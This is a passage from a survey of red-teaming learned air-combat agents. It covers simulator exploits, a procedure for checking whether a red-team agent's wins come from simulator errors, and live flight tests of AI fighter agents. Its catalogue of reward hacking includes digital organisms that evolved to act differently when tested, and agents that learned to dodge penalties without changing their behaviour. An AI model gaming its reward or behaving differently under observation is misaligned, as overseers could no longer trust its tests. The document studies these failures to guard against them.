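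The other large simulations don't use learning. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) derives tactics for guard drones from the mathematics of pursuit and tests them in repeated random trials against intruders with programmed tactics. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) sets 25 defenders against 100 attackers and optimises the defenders' paths. The optimised paths gave better results than staying in place, which let some attackers through to destroy the guarded asset. The defenders also had weapons with 50 per cent more range and twice the rate of fire.

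Saturation means sending more drones than a defence can engage, and in these models the researchers set how many are sent. None of these results shows an attacker learning for itself when to mass its drones and when to hold them back. Testing decoys requires a simulator in which sensors can misidentify objects. In Jiang's simulator, the defence detects drones purely by distance, so a decoy could not deceive it.

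### What the drones could sense, and who attacked them afterwards

The studies in which both sides learned, or in which attackers trained against a frozen team, differ a good deal in what they let a drone know:

| Study | Main set-up | What a drone knows about its opponents | New attacker trained against the finished system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1 against 1 | Exact position and attitude while in view | No |
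| Sánchez Roncero and colleagues | 1 against 1 | Exact position and velocity | No |
| Gavin and Bronz | 3 against 1 | Exact position and velocity | No |
| Ma and colleagues | 1–4 against 2–3 | Attackers see part of the map, victims all of it | Yes |
| Jiang | 25 against 6 | Whatever is in range of it or a linked teammate | Yes |

Ma and colleagues hide information from the attackers but not from the team under attack. A real defence would also lack some information, and an enemy could try to make it lack more, so the experiment probably misses a class of weaknesses. In Jiang's simulator, links between drones fail at random or near a jammer. The jammers can't move or send false messages, so the learned red side can't choose which links to cut.

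Swarm size is a separate problem. Jiang trained a swarm of 200 drones in about five hours on one consumer graphics card, but that run measured computing time. The same method had almost never completed the mission with 25 drones. Until someone trains a large swarm that works, a learned attacker has little to test at that scale except rule-based systems, and nobody in these studies has attacked those on their own.

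For small teams, computing time is not a good reason to avoid training another evader against pursuers that no longer change. Gavin and Bronz trained both sides in five and a half hours on a single graphics card, and training only the evader should take less time.

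## Documented cases of agents exploiting their simulator

Since the early 1980s, researchers have described dozens of cases in which agents exploited flaws in their simulators, mostly in games and simulated robots, and a few in military simulation. Some simulated drones, for example, caught evaders against an invisible boundary, and others could overlap without colliding. A learned opponent can base its entire strategy on such a flaw.

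### Why training finds errors

Red is not rewarded for realism. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human players respect many unwritten limits. An agent has to respect only the limits that the program enforces.

Exploiting a simulator error is also often easier to learn than a tactic. Red may need hundreds of good decisions to win a dogfight properly, but only one or two to trigger a flaw. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) similarly notes that, for programs that improve by simulated evolution, exploiting a loophole in the score is often simpler than doing what the researchers wanted.

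An agent in training also tries far more situations than human testers can. Suppose random manoeuvring triggers a flaw once in a million decisions. Testers who fly 100 fights of 300 decisions each have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. In a training run of 20 million steps, the length that Gleave and colleagues used, the flaw would occur about 20 times by chance alone, and each time it increases the agent's reward, training makes the agent more likely to trigger it again. Learning also requires so much data that researchers prefer lightweight simulators, as Gorton and colleagues note, which leave more out.

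However, training red exposes only simulator errors that help red. If the simulator makes blue's missile too accurate, red loses more often, and there is no strange win to investigate. A tester can look for such errors by freezing red and training blue against it.

### Physics, information, scoring and interfaces

*Physics errors* let a vehicle do something impossible. The published case closest to air combat dates from 1997, when Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft after they land on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. According to Lehman and colleagues, these solutions created a force too large for the program to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulation recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

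In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) describe training "artificial commanders" for a ground attack, using an adapted version of StarCraft II and a military simulator called OpSim. In early experiments, an agent drove armoured vehicles across terrain that should have been impassable. The main obstacle in the scenario was a dry riverbed with few crossing points, which an agent that can cross anywhere has no need to fight for. They warn that such exploits often go unnoticed until someone studies the trained agent's behaviour.

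*Information errors* give an agent knowledge that a real vehicle would lack. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play Doom, a shooting game, inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent had access to the network's internal state and learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing, a trick that exploited the imitation rather than the real game. A regular pattern can also leak information. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated organisms that were supposed to learn which objects were edible. Food and poison always alternated, so the organisms learned to reverse their last choice and ignored the objects. An agent that always starts from the same position, as in *BVR Gym*, could memorise a fight in a similar way.

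*Scoring errors* reward the wrong result. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles for testing learning algorithms, agents earned rewards for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. The first attack on KataGo, which won by passing under computer scoring rules, also belongs in this group, and perhaps the head-on gunnery in the AlphaDogfight Trials does too.

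*Time-step and interface errors* come from how the program runs. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual swimming creatures in the 1990s, found that some moved at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts. The simulator used the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant during each time step. For a limb that swings on a spring f times a second, this method multiplies the energy at every step of Δt seconds by

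1 + (2πfΔt)².

At 1,000 steps per second, a limb that swings once a second gains 4 per cent more energy each second. If it swings ten times a second, its energy grows about 51-fold each second. Drag could hide the 4 per cent gain but probably not the 51-fold one.

Long time steps also let objects pass through each other. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, simulated soft robots evolved very small bodies because the program used longer steps for them. Their lowest parts sank into the ground between steps, and the program's correction pushed the robots along. A missile model could have a similar fault. If a missile and an aircraft close at 1,500 metres per second and the program checks the distance between them every tenth of a second, they move 150 metres closer between checks. If the warhead works within 10 metres, a missile on a perfect collision course has only a 20/150, or 13 per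 cent, chance of being close enough at one of the checks. Red could learn to survive by flying straight at the missile.

Interfaces between programs also cause errors. In early runs of the StarCraft challenge, rewards rose and training seemed to be going well. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control, so that StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought the battle for them. An aircraft that switches to a scripted autopilot at the edge of the map could give a learned red agent the same opportunity.

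### EURISKO's fleets

In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won a national tournament of the wargame Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, which he had never played before. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic warships, and the fleets then fight. A program called EURISKO designed the winning fleet, as Lenat describes in *EURISKO* (1983).

EURISKO, which did not use reinforcement learning, started with a fleet of about 20 large ships. It altered the design, simulated battles between the old and new fleets, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. It ran some 10,000 battles, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Each morning Lenat removed rules that looked wrong and rewarded those that looked promising. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the win and the program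 with 40 per cent.

Most rivals brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank five. After four exchanges it had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. The fleet also relied on oddities in the rules:

- A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left 100 and did no harm.
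- Most ships carried a single laser, which was there only to absorb damage because of the way the rules distributed hits.
- One tiny ship was so agile that normal enemy ships couldn't hit it. If the fleet was losing, this ship could hold the line while all the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would in effect start again. Lenat's opponent in the final surrendered after hearing this.

Lenat wrote that EURISKO had found "unrealistic loopholes" and that little of what it found might apply to real naval design. For 1982 the organisers changed the rules, including a ban on repairs, and most of the fleet's unusual features lost their value. EURISKO then designed a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships and won again. The rule change worked much like testing the first fleet in a second simulator. The unhittable ship no longer had a purpose, but it was still useful to follow the general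 design rule of choosing values near an extreme but not at it.

People could find part of the idea without EURISKO, since a less extreme version of the fleet came second in 1981. Much of the story depends on Lenat's own account, because EURISKO's code did not become public until he died in 2023, according to LessWrong.

### Hide-and-seek

EURISKO exploited written rules. The agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment exploited simulated physics. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game. Nobody rewarded the agents for using objects, but both sides learned to use them:

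| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers climb over the walls on ramps |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

In a hide-and-seek game built by Baker and colleagues, seekers learned to surf on boxes. A seeker used a ramp that the hiders had locked in place to climb onto a box, then grabbed the box and moved. The box moved with the seeker on top because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. The flaw existed from the first game, but the seekers needed about 270 million more games after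 that stage to learn to use it.

The hiders learned to lock every box to stop the seekers from surfing, an attack that would be impossible outside the simulator, but teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do so. If developers retrain blue on red's wins without first checking that those attacks are realistic, blue may also give up useful behaviour to stop attacks that cannot happen.

Packt Hub reports that hiders also pushed ramps through the arena's outer wall and that seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air. Some hiders kept running away behind a box until the researchers penalised agents for leaving the play area.

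Newer agents may need less time to find such flaws. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeated the game with one hider and one seeker, using a pretrained agent that reasons about what happened and revises how it plays. This agent learned to use tools much faster than agents trained from scratch.

### How common are such exploits?

These cases show that agents exploit their simulators, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions, and Dharna and colleagues present 26. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another catalogue with dozens of examples. None of these collections counts the training runs in which nothing odd happened. They also leave out exploits that nobody noticed, so they could understate the frequency of exploits as easily as overstate it. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, which describes the hide-and-seek experiments,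 says that agents exploit their environment "quite often" but gives no figure.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, came closer to measuring how often agents exploit their environments. They ran automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. But a detector counts only the kinds of exploit its designers thought of. Nobody has published a rate for combat simulators, and a rate for Atari games would be a poor guide to how often agents find exploits in simulated missile fights.

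### Where a red win comes from

A red win can have three sources, and each calls for a different repair:

| Source | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A real weakness in blue | Blue always turns the same way after a radar warning | Blue |
| An error in the simulator | Red passes through a missile between time steps | The simulator |
| An unrealistic licence for red | Red knows where blue is without detecting it | Red's information, limits or reward |

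Agents can win unrealistically even if the simulator calculates everything correctly, because the reward may favour unrealistic tactics. Goecks and colleagues found that their agents would sacrifice units for a higher final score. A human commander might not accept that trade, though whether it is unrealistic depends on the enemy being simulated.

A single win can have several causes. Red may use perfect information to time its attack, and blue may then react badly because of a real fault. The masking test showed that the runner's own reactions made it fall against the humanoid that won by lying down, even though that win looked like a simulator exploit.

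### Checking a win step by step

The procedure below starts with the frozen red and blue policies and the starting positions of the fights that red won. The most resource-intensive test comes last.

1. *Replay the fights in a second simulator.* Let both policies choose their actions again, because recorded controls soon stop making sense if the physics differs slightly. A failure here doesn't settle the matter. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, notes that most learned air-combat agents fail in environments slightly different from the one they trained in. Train red a little longer in the second simulator and see whether it starts winning again.
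2. *Vary the physics.* Halve the time step first. Real flight has no time steps, so a win that disappears is probably a numerical error. Then change drag, thrust and missile performance by a few per cent. Be suspicious of a win that needs one exact value.
3. *Add noise and delay.* Give red the sensor errors and time lags that a real aircraft would have. If it stops winning, it depended on information that was too good.
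4. *Limit red to feasible actions.* Apply the enemy's limits on fuel, turning, weapons and sensors. Retrain red under them, because it may otherwise lose just for lack of practice.
5. *Ask an expert.* Ask which physical law or equipment limit rules the tactic out, not whether it looks sensible. In one of Lehman and colleagues' cases, a geologist rightly dismissed high-scoring maps of underground rock as absurd. But when DeepMind's AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016, Go players thought that the operator had made a mistake, and the move turned out to be brilliant.
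6. *Test live.* Start with a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which the real flight computer runs on simulated sensor readings, and then fly. Dantas and colleagues name software- and hardware-in-the-loop tests as the next step for their own air-combat agents.

If a simulator error caused red's behavior, the tester should fix it and train red again, because one error can hide another. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who used simulated evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the project.

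Finding a simulator error is still useful. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a trained agent that found a shortcut through a game map. A scripted agent missed the shortcut because it followed its navigation system. Goecks and colleagues also suggest using reinforcement learning to find and repair weak points in simulators.

### What realism rules can hide

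Developers can try to prevent unrealistic play during training by correcting the simulator, forbidding certain actions or penalising them. Correcting the simulator is usually the best option because it removes the error and leaves red free to try everything else. The designers of the StarCraft challenge did this by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

Forbidding actions can remove real solutions too. In a standard test for simulated humanoids, the program ends a run when the body drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes walking easier to learn. Dharna and colleagues recount that when researchers removed this rule in 2024, the humanoid fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. Similarly, a combat simulator that ends a fight whenever an aircraft drops below 1,000 feet would rule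 out any attack made from lower down. If the AlphaDogfight organisers had enforced the safety rules of pilot training, nobody would have seen Heron's head-on attack or asked whether it could work.

If red is penalised for unrealistic behaviour, it may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the behaviour. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tested mutant digital organisms separately to remove those whose mutations made them copy themselves faster. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. Ofria then made the inputs random, and organisms evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, so many of them passed. Shihab and colleagues report countermeasures that reduced exploits by at most 54.6 per cent in controlled tests, and warn about the drawbacks of false alarms. For a red team, a false alarm could mean discarding a real weakness.

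A reasonable compromise is to train one red agent with realism limits and another without them. The restricted agent's wins are easier to defend, and the tester can check the other's extra wins as described above. It also helps to record breaches of realism without including them in the reward, much as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to log real task results separately.

Neither red will reveal an error that the training and test simulators share. Both may use JSBSim for flight, or the same public estimate of a missile's range. If neither simulator includes wreckage from a destroyed aircraft, red can fly through the space the wreckage would occupy in both. Random variation has the same limit, because it changes only the settings that someone thought to make adjustable. The second simulator should therefore come from a different team using different data, and the tester should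 compare both simulators with flight records.

Live tests can also have quirks that a system exploits. Dharna and colleagues include a case, published in 2002, in which researchers used simulated evolution to configure a real electronic circuit to generate a steady signal. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly by picking up radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and would presumably have failed anywhere else. A drone that passes its tests in one room, under one set of tracking cameras, also needs to be tested at another site.

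## Flight tests of agents trained against simulated opponents

Live flight is the strictest test of what an agent learned in simulation, because a simulator only approximates the physics of a real aircraft. Since December 2022, American and Swedish test pilots have handed control of real fighters to AI agents in several series of flights. The results are good evidence that an agent trained in a simulator can still fly its manoeuvres in a real aircraft. They are much weaker evidence of how it would cope with an opponent trained to beat it, because no public account establishes that any opponent in these flights had such training.

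### First flights on the X-62A

Most of the American flights used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which had held the 2020 simulated contest, put its agents on it in December 2022. The programme had planned to fly smaller aircraft first, and skipping that phase saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

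Agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December. According to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, ACE's agents dogfought "constructive AI red-team agents", while agents from a separate Air Force Research Laboratory programme fought a simulated adversary beyond visual range. In military testing, a *constructive* opponent is one that a computer generates and controls, so in the dogfights the X-62A manoeuvred against an aircraft that existed only in software. The agents flew for more than 17 hours in total, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023).

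EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and Johns Hopkins APL supplied agents to ACE. APL had also run the 2020 contest for DARPA. According to APL, all the agents ran inside its program, which connected them to the aircraft, simulated the weapons and applied the training rules.

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that the team had no major problems but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA has not published those differences, so an outsider can't tell whether an agent turned slightly wider than expected or repeatedly failed to reach a firing position. A red team would want to know, because the larger the differences, the less it can trust a red win in the same simulator.

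The engineers responded by changing the agents frequently. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. The team also retrained the agents daily, according to The Washington Times (2024).

This was a quick way to improve the agents, but it makes the flight results hard to pool. The 21 flights tested many versions of the program, most of which flew too little to support an estimate of their own. The official video on the campaign reports no violations of the training rules. Even if every flight had tested one unchanged program, that record would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a violation on more than about 13 per cent of flights.

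### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The agents started with defensive set-ups, then flew offensive ones, and finally made nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were just over a second from collision. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A throughout and never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights.

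Who won the dogfights has not been made public. Hefron told reporters that the results were classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). But Kendall was describing a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and it isn't clear whether the AI won in the air or in a simulator.

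Hefron said the agents consistently beat human pilots in the simulator, but the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. An aircraft that can exceed its structural g limit can turn more tightly than one that stays within it, so some of those wins may have depended on manoeuvres that would have broken a real F-16. The engineers added the limit before the flight tests.

The X-62A's safety system, which dates from the late 1990s, provided a second layer of protection, separate from the agents. It monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a *safety trip* disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the system kept the risk of every test no greater than that of normal F-16 flying, even with "completely unproven robots"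 in control.

The same protection restricts what a flight can show. If an agent's best tactic takes it past a limit, the safety system ends the attempt before anyone sees whether the tactic works. Separation rules have a similar effect. Shield AI gives 1,000 feet as the minimum distance from other aircraft in its tests. Trying the close head-on attacks that won the 2020 contest would have been reckless, and under this rule the live flights couldn't show whether those attacks would work in reality.

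*An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) describes a flight on 2 May 2024 in which Kendall rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it against a human pilot. The flight demonstrated considerable trust in the safety arrangements. The public accounts don't give the outcome of the fight, however, so, as with the earlier flights, they don't show how well the agent fought.

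### A developer's account of retraining

Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the company behind the winning agent of 2020, and later flew its own agents on the X-62A. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives the most detailed public account of a habit learned in simulation that caused problems in flight. This is the company's own account, and nobody else has published data to check it against.

By that account, the agents trained in simulation, fighting millions of dogfights a day in a league of increasingly capable opponents. Engineers then ran each agent in a more detailed simulation and on real aircraft hardware before it flew. To qualify, an agent was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90 per cent of fights it started with the advantage, and to die in fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive. Smooth control and accurate gunnery also counted.

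In early flights, pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that slows the aircraft's approach as it gets nearer. The engineers built this constraint into training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved in the next tests.

Shield AI doesn't explain why the agent needed the correction after passing all those simulated fights. The simulator may have made a fast approach look easier to control than it was. Or the approach may have worked well enough as a combat tactic but been unpleasant or unsafe to fly beside, in which case the pilots corrected it for comfort or safety rather than to fix an error in the simulated physics. The company doesn't give hit rates from before and after the change, which might have shown which explanation is right.

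Either way, the new rule created a new version of blue. An opponent that knew how closing speed depended on distance could predict part of the agent's approach. That might not help it much, but finding out would require freezing the corrected agent and training a new red against it. Shield AI's account doesn't include such a test or identify the opponents behind the 90 per cent requirement, which could be easy to meet against weak ones. The same caveat applies to the 99.9 per cent win rate that Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng gave for the company's fighter agent in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

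### Have Remy

Have Remy, a Test Pilot School project in 2025, set out to study the move from simulator to aircraft more directly. Students and engineers from Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works trained agents to do one thing, which was to evade an incoming missile. Aerospace America describes how the project worked:

1. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents.
2. The agents practised in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions.
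3. The best of them moved up to simulations of medium and then high fidelity.
4. Students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents fly the manoeuvres planned for the real aircraft.
5. At least five agents flew the X-62A, in about six flights in the autumn of 2025.

Varying the conditions, as in step 2, is called domain randomisation. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope was that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range of variations the agents had practised on.

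The crew took off manually, then chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The agent reacted to a simulated missile until it dodged the missile, was hit, or exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points in total, which works out to an average of 17 or more per flight.

The agents mostly did what the pilots expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. But once, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing, whereas a pilot would have banked left and pulled. Pushing the nose down made the wings generate lift towards the aircraft's belly, and because the aircraft was banked right, that force pointed left. The crew floated against their straps through a wide outside turn that ended in a dive, and Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating".

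Pilots avoid this kind of manoeuvre partly because the human body tolerates negative g badly. An uncrewed aircraft doesn't have this problem, so an analyst who scripts an enemy drone from pilots' habits might leave the manoeuvre out. The flight proved that a real F-16 can fly the manoeuvre under an agent's control, but not that it would defeat a real missile, because the missile was still a computer model. If that model handled negative-g turns badly, the manoeuvre would have worked as well in the air as it had in training.

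The project tested whether agents trained this way could transfer to a real aircraft, and its members agreed that they had. It was not designed to measure how often the agents survived, and some scenarios were impossible to survive. Lockheed Martin says that its engineers could recreate the agents' live behaviour in simulation and deliver updates within hours, and that new monitoring software measured how closely each agent reproduced its simulated performance. The company has not published those measurements. With five or more agents flown, it would be very informative to compare how they ranked in simulation with how they ranked in the air. If the rankings differed much, testers should also be wary of using simulator scores to choose the most dangerous red agent.

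In Have Remy, the agents learned to escape a simulated missile. The public accounts give no indication that anything on the missile's side also learned. The test would have been much harder against an opponent that had learned when and from where to launch by taking thousands of practice shots at one frozen agent.

### Flights with real sensors

Brigadier General James Valpiani, a former commandant of the school who later managed a DARPA programme, said in July 2026 that agents in DARPA's earlier X-62A tests had "perfect" information and did not use live sensors. The 2020 contest had the same weakness. An agent that is always given its opponent's exact position has no experience of losing track of the opponent.

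In three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab gave control of a Gripen E to Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, for combat beyond visual range. Helsing trains Centaur with reinforcement learning, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. On the third flight the opponent was a crewed Gripen D. The Gripen E's own sensors supplied the target data, and Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated weapons, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*.

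Accounts of the other two flights differ. Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), which carries Saab's press release, describes all three as flights of the real aircraft. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that the first two took place "via a simulator". The Gripen E probably flew all three times but met only simulated opponents on the first two. Either way, the published 2025 evidence includes only one flight against a real aircraft.

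Saab said that the trials also tested Centaur with changing mission conditions and with important data missing. This is useful because agents often learn to depend on information that won't always be available in a real fight. But the testers chose which data to remove, and a learned opponent might have found a worse time for Centaur to lose radar contact. In November 2026, Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that agents trained in simulation were flying the Gripen E in further trials beyond visual range.

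The X-62A got real sensor data in April 2026, in a project called HAVE HEAT. An infrared pod on the aircraft tracked a live T-38 training jet, and an agent used the pod's data to steer into position for an intercept. The aircraft made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The number of failed attempts and how hard the T-38's pilot tried to get away are not public. The Air Force plans to give the X-62A a radar next.

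### VENOM and combat beyond visual range

The X-62A is one of a kind, which limits how far its results apply to ordinary fighters. VENOM, a joint programme of the Air Force and DARPA, has therefore fitted several standard F-16s with equipment that lets an agent fly them, including an automatic throttle. A pilot can switch between human and AI control, and the aircraft's original software is unchanged. These F-16s began check flights in June 2026, and DARPA (2026) announced the first flight under AI control on 16 July.

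On that flight a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land. The flight tested the equipment more than tactics. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR) is doing the tactical work, developing agents for groups of aircraft that fight beyond visual range. Valpiani told Aerospace America that the agents would train in stages, much as new pilots do. They would start with dogfights, move on to duels at growing distances, then fight two against two and finally four against four. At some point they would also face electronic warfare.

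AIR should provide a much better check on simulation than ACE could. Its agents have to work with the sensors, communications and flight behaviour of the operational fleet, and they get only the information a pilot in the same cockpit would have. Weapons will still be simulated, but with the missile models human pilots train with. These conditions remove much of the unrealistic help that agents had on the X-62A, although any errors in the missile models remain.

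Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that by September 2026 AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights and that combat beyond visual range was the next step. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who took over AIR that summer, told Shephard in *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that the programme would move from single aircraft to groups.

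*FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that on 26 October two FQ-44A Fury drones flew coordinated air-combat manoeuvres under Shield AI's Hivemind software, the first time two aircraft of this class had done so. Aircraft like these have no safety pilot to take over when an agent behaves unexpectedly, so it is more important to find the agent's weaknesses before flight.

### Did any agent meet an opponent trained to beat it?

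The table compares the opponents in the main tests.

| Test | Opponent | What the agent knew about it | Was the opponent trained against this agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, December 2022 | Simulated "AI red-team agents" | Perfect information | Not disclosed |
| ACE, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Perfect information | No sign of it |
| Gripen E, June 2025 | Crewed Gripen D | Data from the aircraft's own sensors | No sign of it |
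| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Simulated missile | Simulated missile data | No sign of it |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Live T-38 | Data from an infrared pod | No sign of it |

The December 2022 flights come closest to involving adversarial policies, each trained against one developer's frozen agent. "AI red-team agents" could mean such policies, but it could just as easily mean opponents like those APL built for every team in the 2020 contest, some of which were scripted. APL says that it used harder opponents in later simulated contests, including two-against-one fights, but doesn't say how it trained them. The daily changes to the blue agents also make adversarial policies less likely, since a red agent trained against one version might have been out of date within days.

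Such a test would not be difficult to fly. The X-62A can already fight an opponent that exists only in software, so there would be no risk of colliding with a second aircraft. A tester could freeze the blue agent for one series of flights, train a red agent against it on the ground, and load that red agent as the opponent.

But only blue would fly with real drag and engine lag, while red and both sides' missiles would still be simulated. If red survives in simulation only because a missile model skips over it between time steps, blue's simulated missile would skip over it in the X-62A test too, and the test would seem to confirm a tactic that depends on a simulator flaw. A red win that survives this test doesn't depend on errors in *blue's* flight model, but it may still depend on errors elsewhere in the simulation.

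A test can check red's manoeuvres as well only if red flies a real aircraft. With several VENOM F-16s, the Air Force could put the frozen agent in one and the agent trained to defeat it in another, with a safety pilot in each. DARPA has not said who or what will fly the opposing side in AIR's fights, and it declined to name the companies that developed the agents. The scores of the 2023 dogfights are also still secret, so a test of this kind could already have taken place without any public record.

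## Comparisons with human pilots and the question of a thinking enemy

In the flight tests, pilots mostly checked whether an agent could fly safely and do what it had learned. Simulator studies have gone further by examining how well an artificial opponent stands in for an enemy, usually because an air force wanted better opponents for pilot training. This matters to a red team for a different reason, because a blue system could pass a test against learned opponents and still fail in war if those opponents lack something that real enemies have.

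### The abilities of a thinking enemy

The term "thinking enemy" is too vague to test, but an experimenter can test the abilities it implies separately. The table shows assessments of a learned opponent whose policy is frozen after training.

| Ability | Does a learned opponent have it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues its own aims | No | People write the reward |
| Adapts during a fight | It could | Memory, and practice against varied opponents |
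| Adapts between fights | By design in training, not once frozen | Whether learning continues |
| Deceives | It could | Whether misleading blue earns reward |
| Acts on limited knowledge | It could | What the simulator hides from it |
| Counts its losses | It could | Whether the reward includes them |
| Changes the problem | No | The simulator fixes the equipment, targets and actions |

Four of the seven depend on the tester's choices. To make red count its losses, for example, the tester has to assign them a value. If an attack kills blue 60 per cent of the time and red loses its own aircraft half the time, red should attack when its aircraft is worth less than 1.2 times blue's. Gorton and colleagues describe a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a separate reward for each concern, including fuel, safety and staying undetected, but someone still has to decide how much each one matters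 to the enemy.

The last ability is the hardest to supply. An enemy that keeps losing air fights may buy a longer-range missile, bomb the airfield instead, or refuse to fight. Refusing is sometimes possible in a simulator, but the attackers that beat the simulated humanoids scored the same for a draw as for a loss, so a draw by refusing would have earned them no more than losing.

### ALPHA against a retired colonel

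*Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes ALPHA, a program that flies enemy aircraft in AFSIM for pilots to train against. Its policy is a tree of *fuzzy* rules, in which a statement such as "the enemy is close" can be partly true. If "the enemy is in pursuit" is 0.4 true and "the enemy is close" is 0.7 true, a rule that requires both applies with strength 0.4, the smaller of the two. Simulated evolution, rather than reinforcement learning, tuned the rules. ALPHA trained first against the Air Force Research Laboratory's older controller and then against frozen versions of itself.

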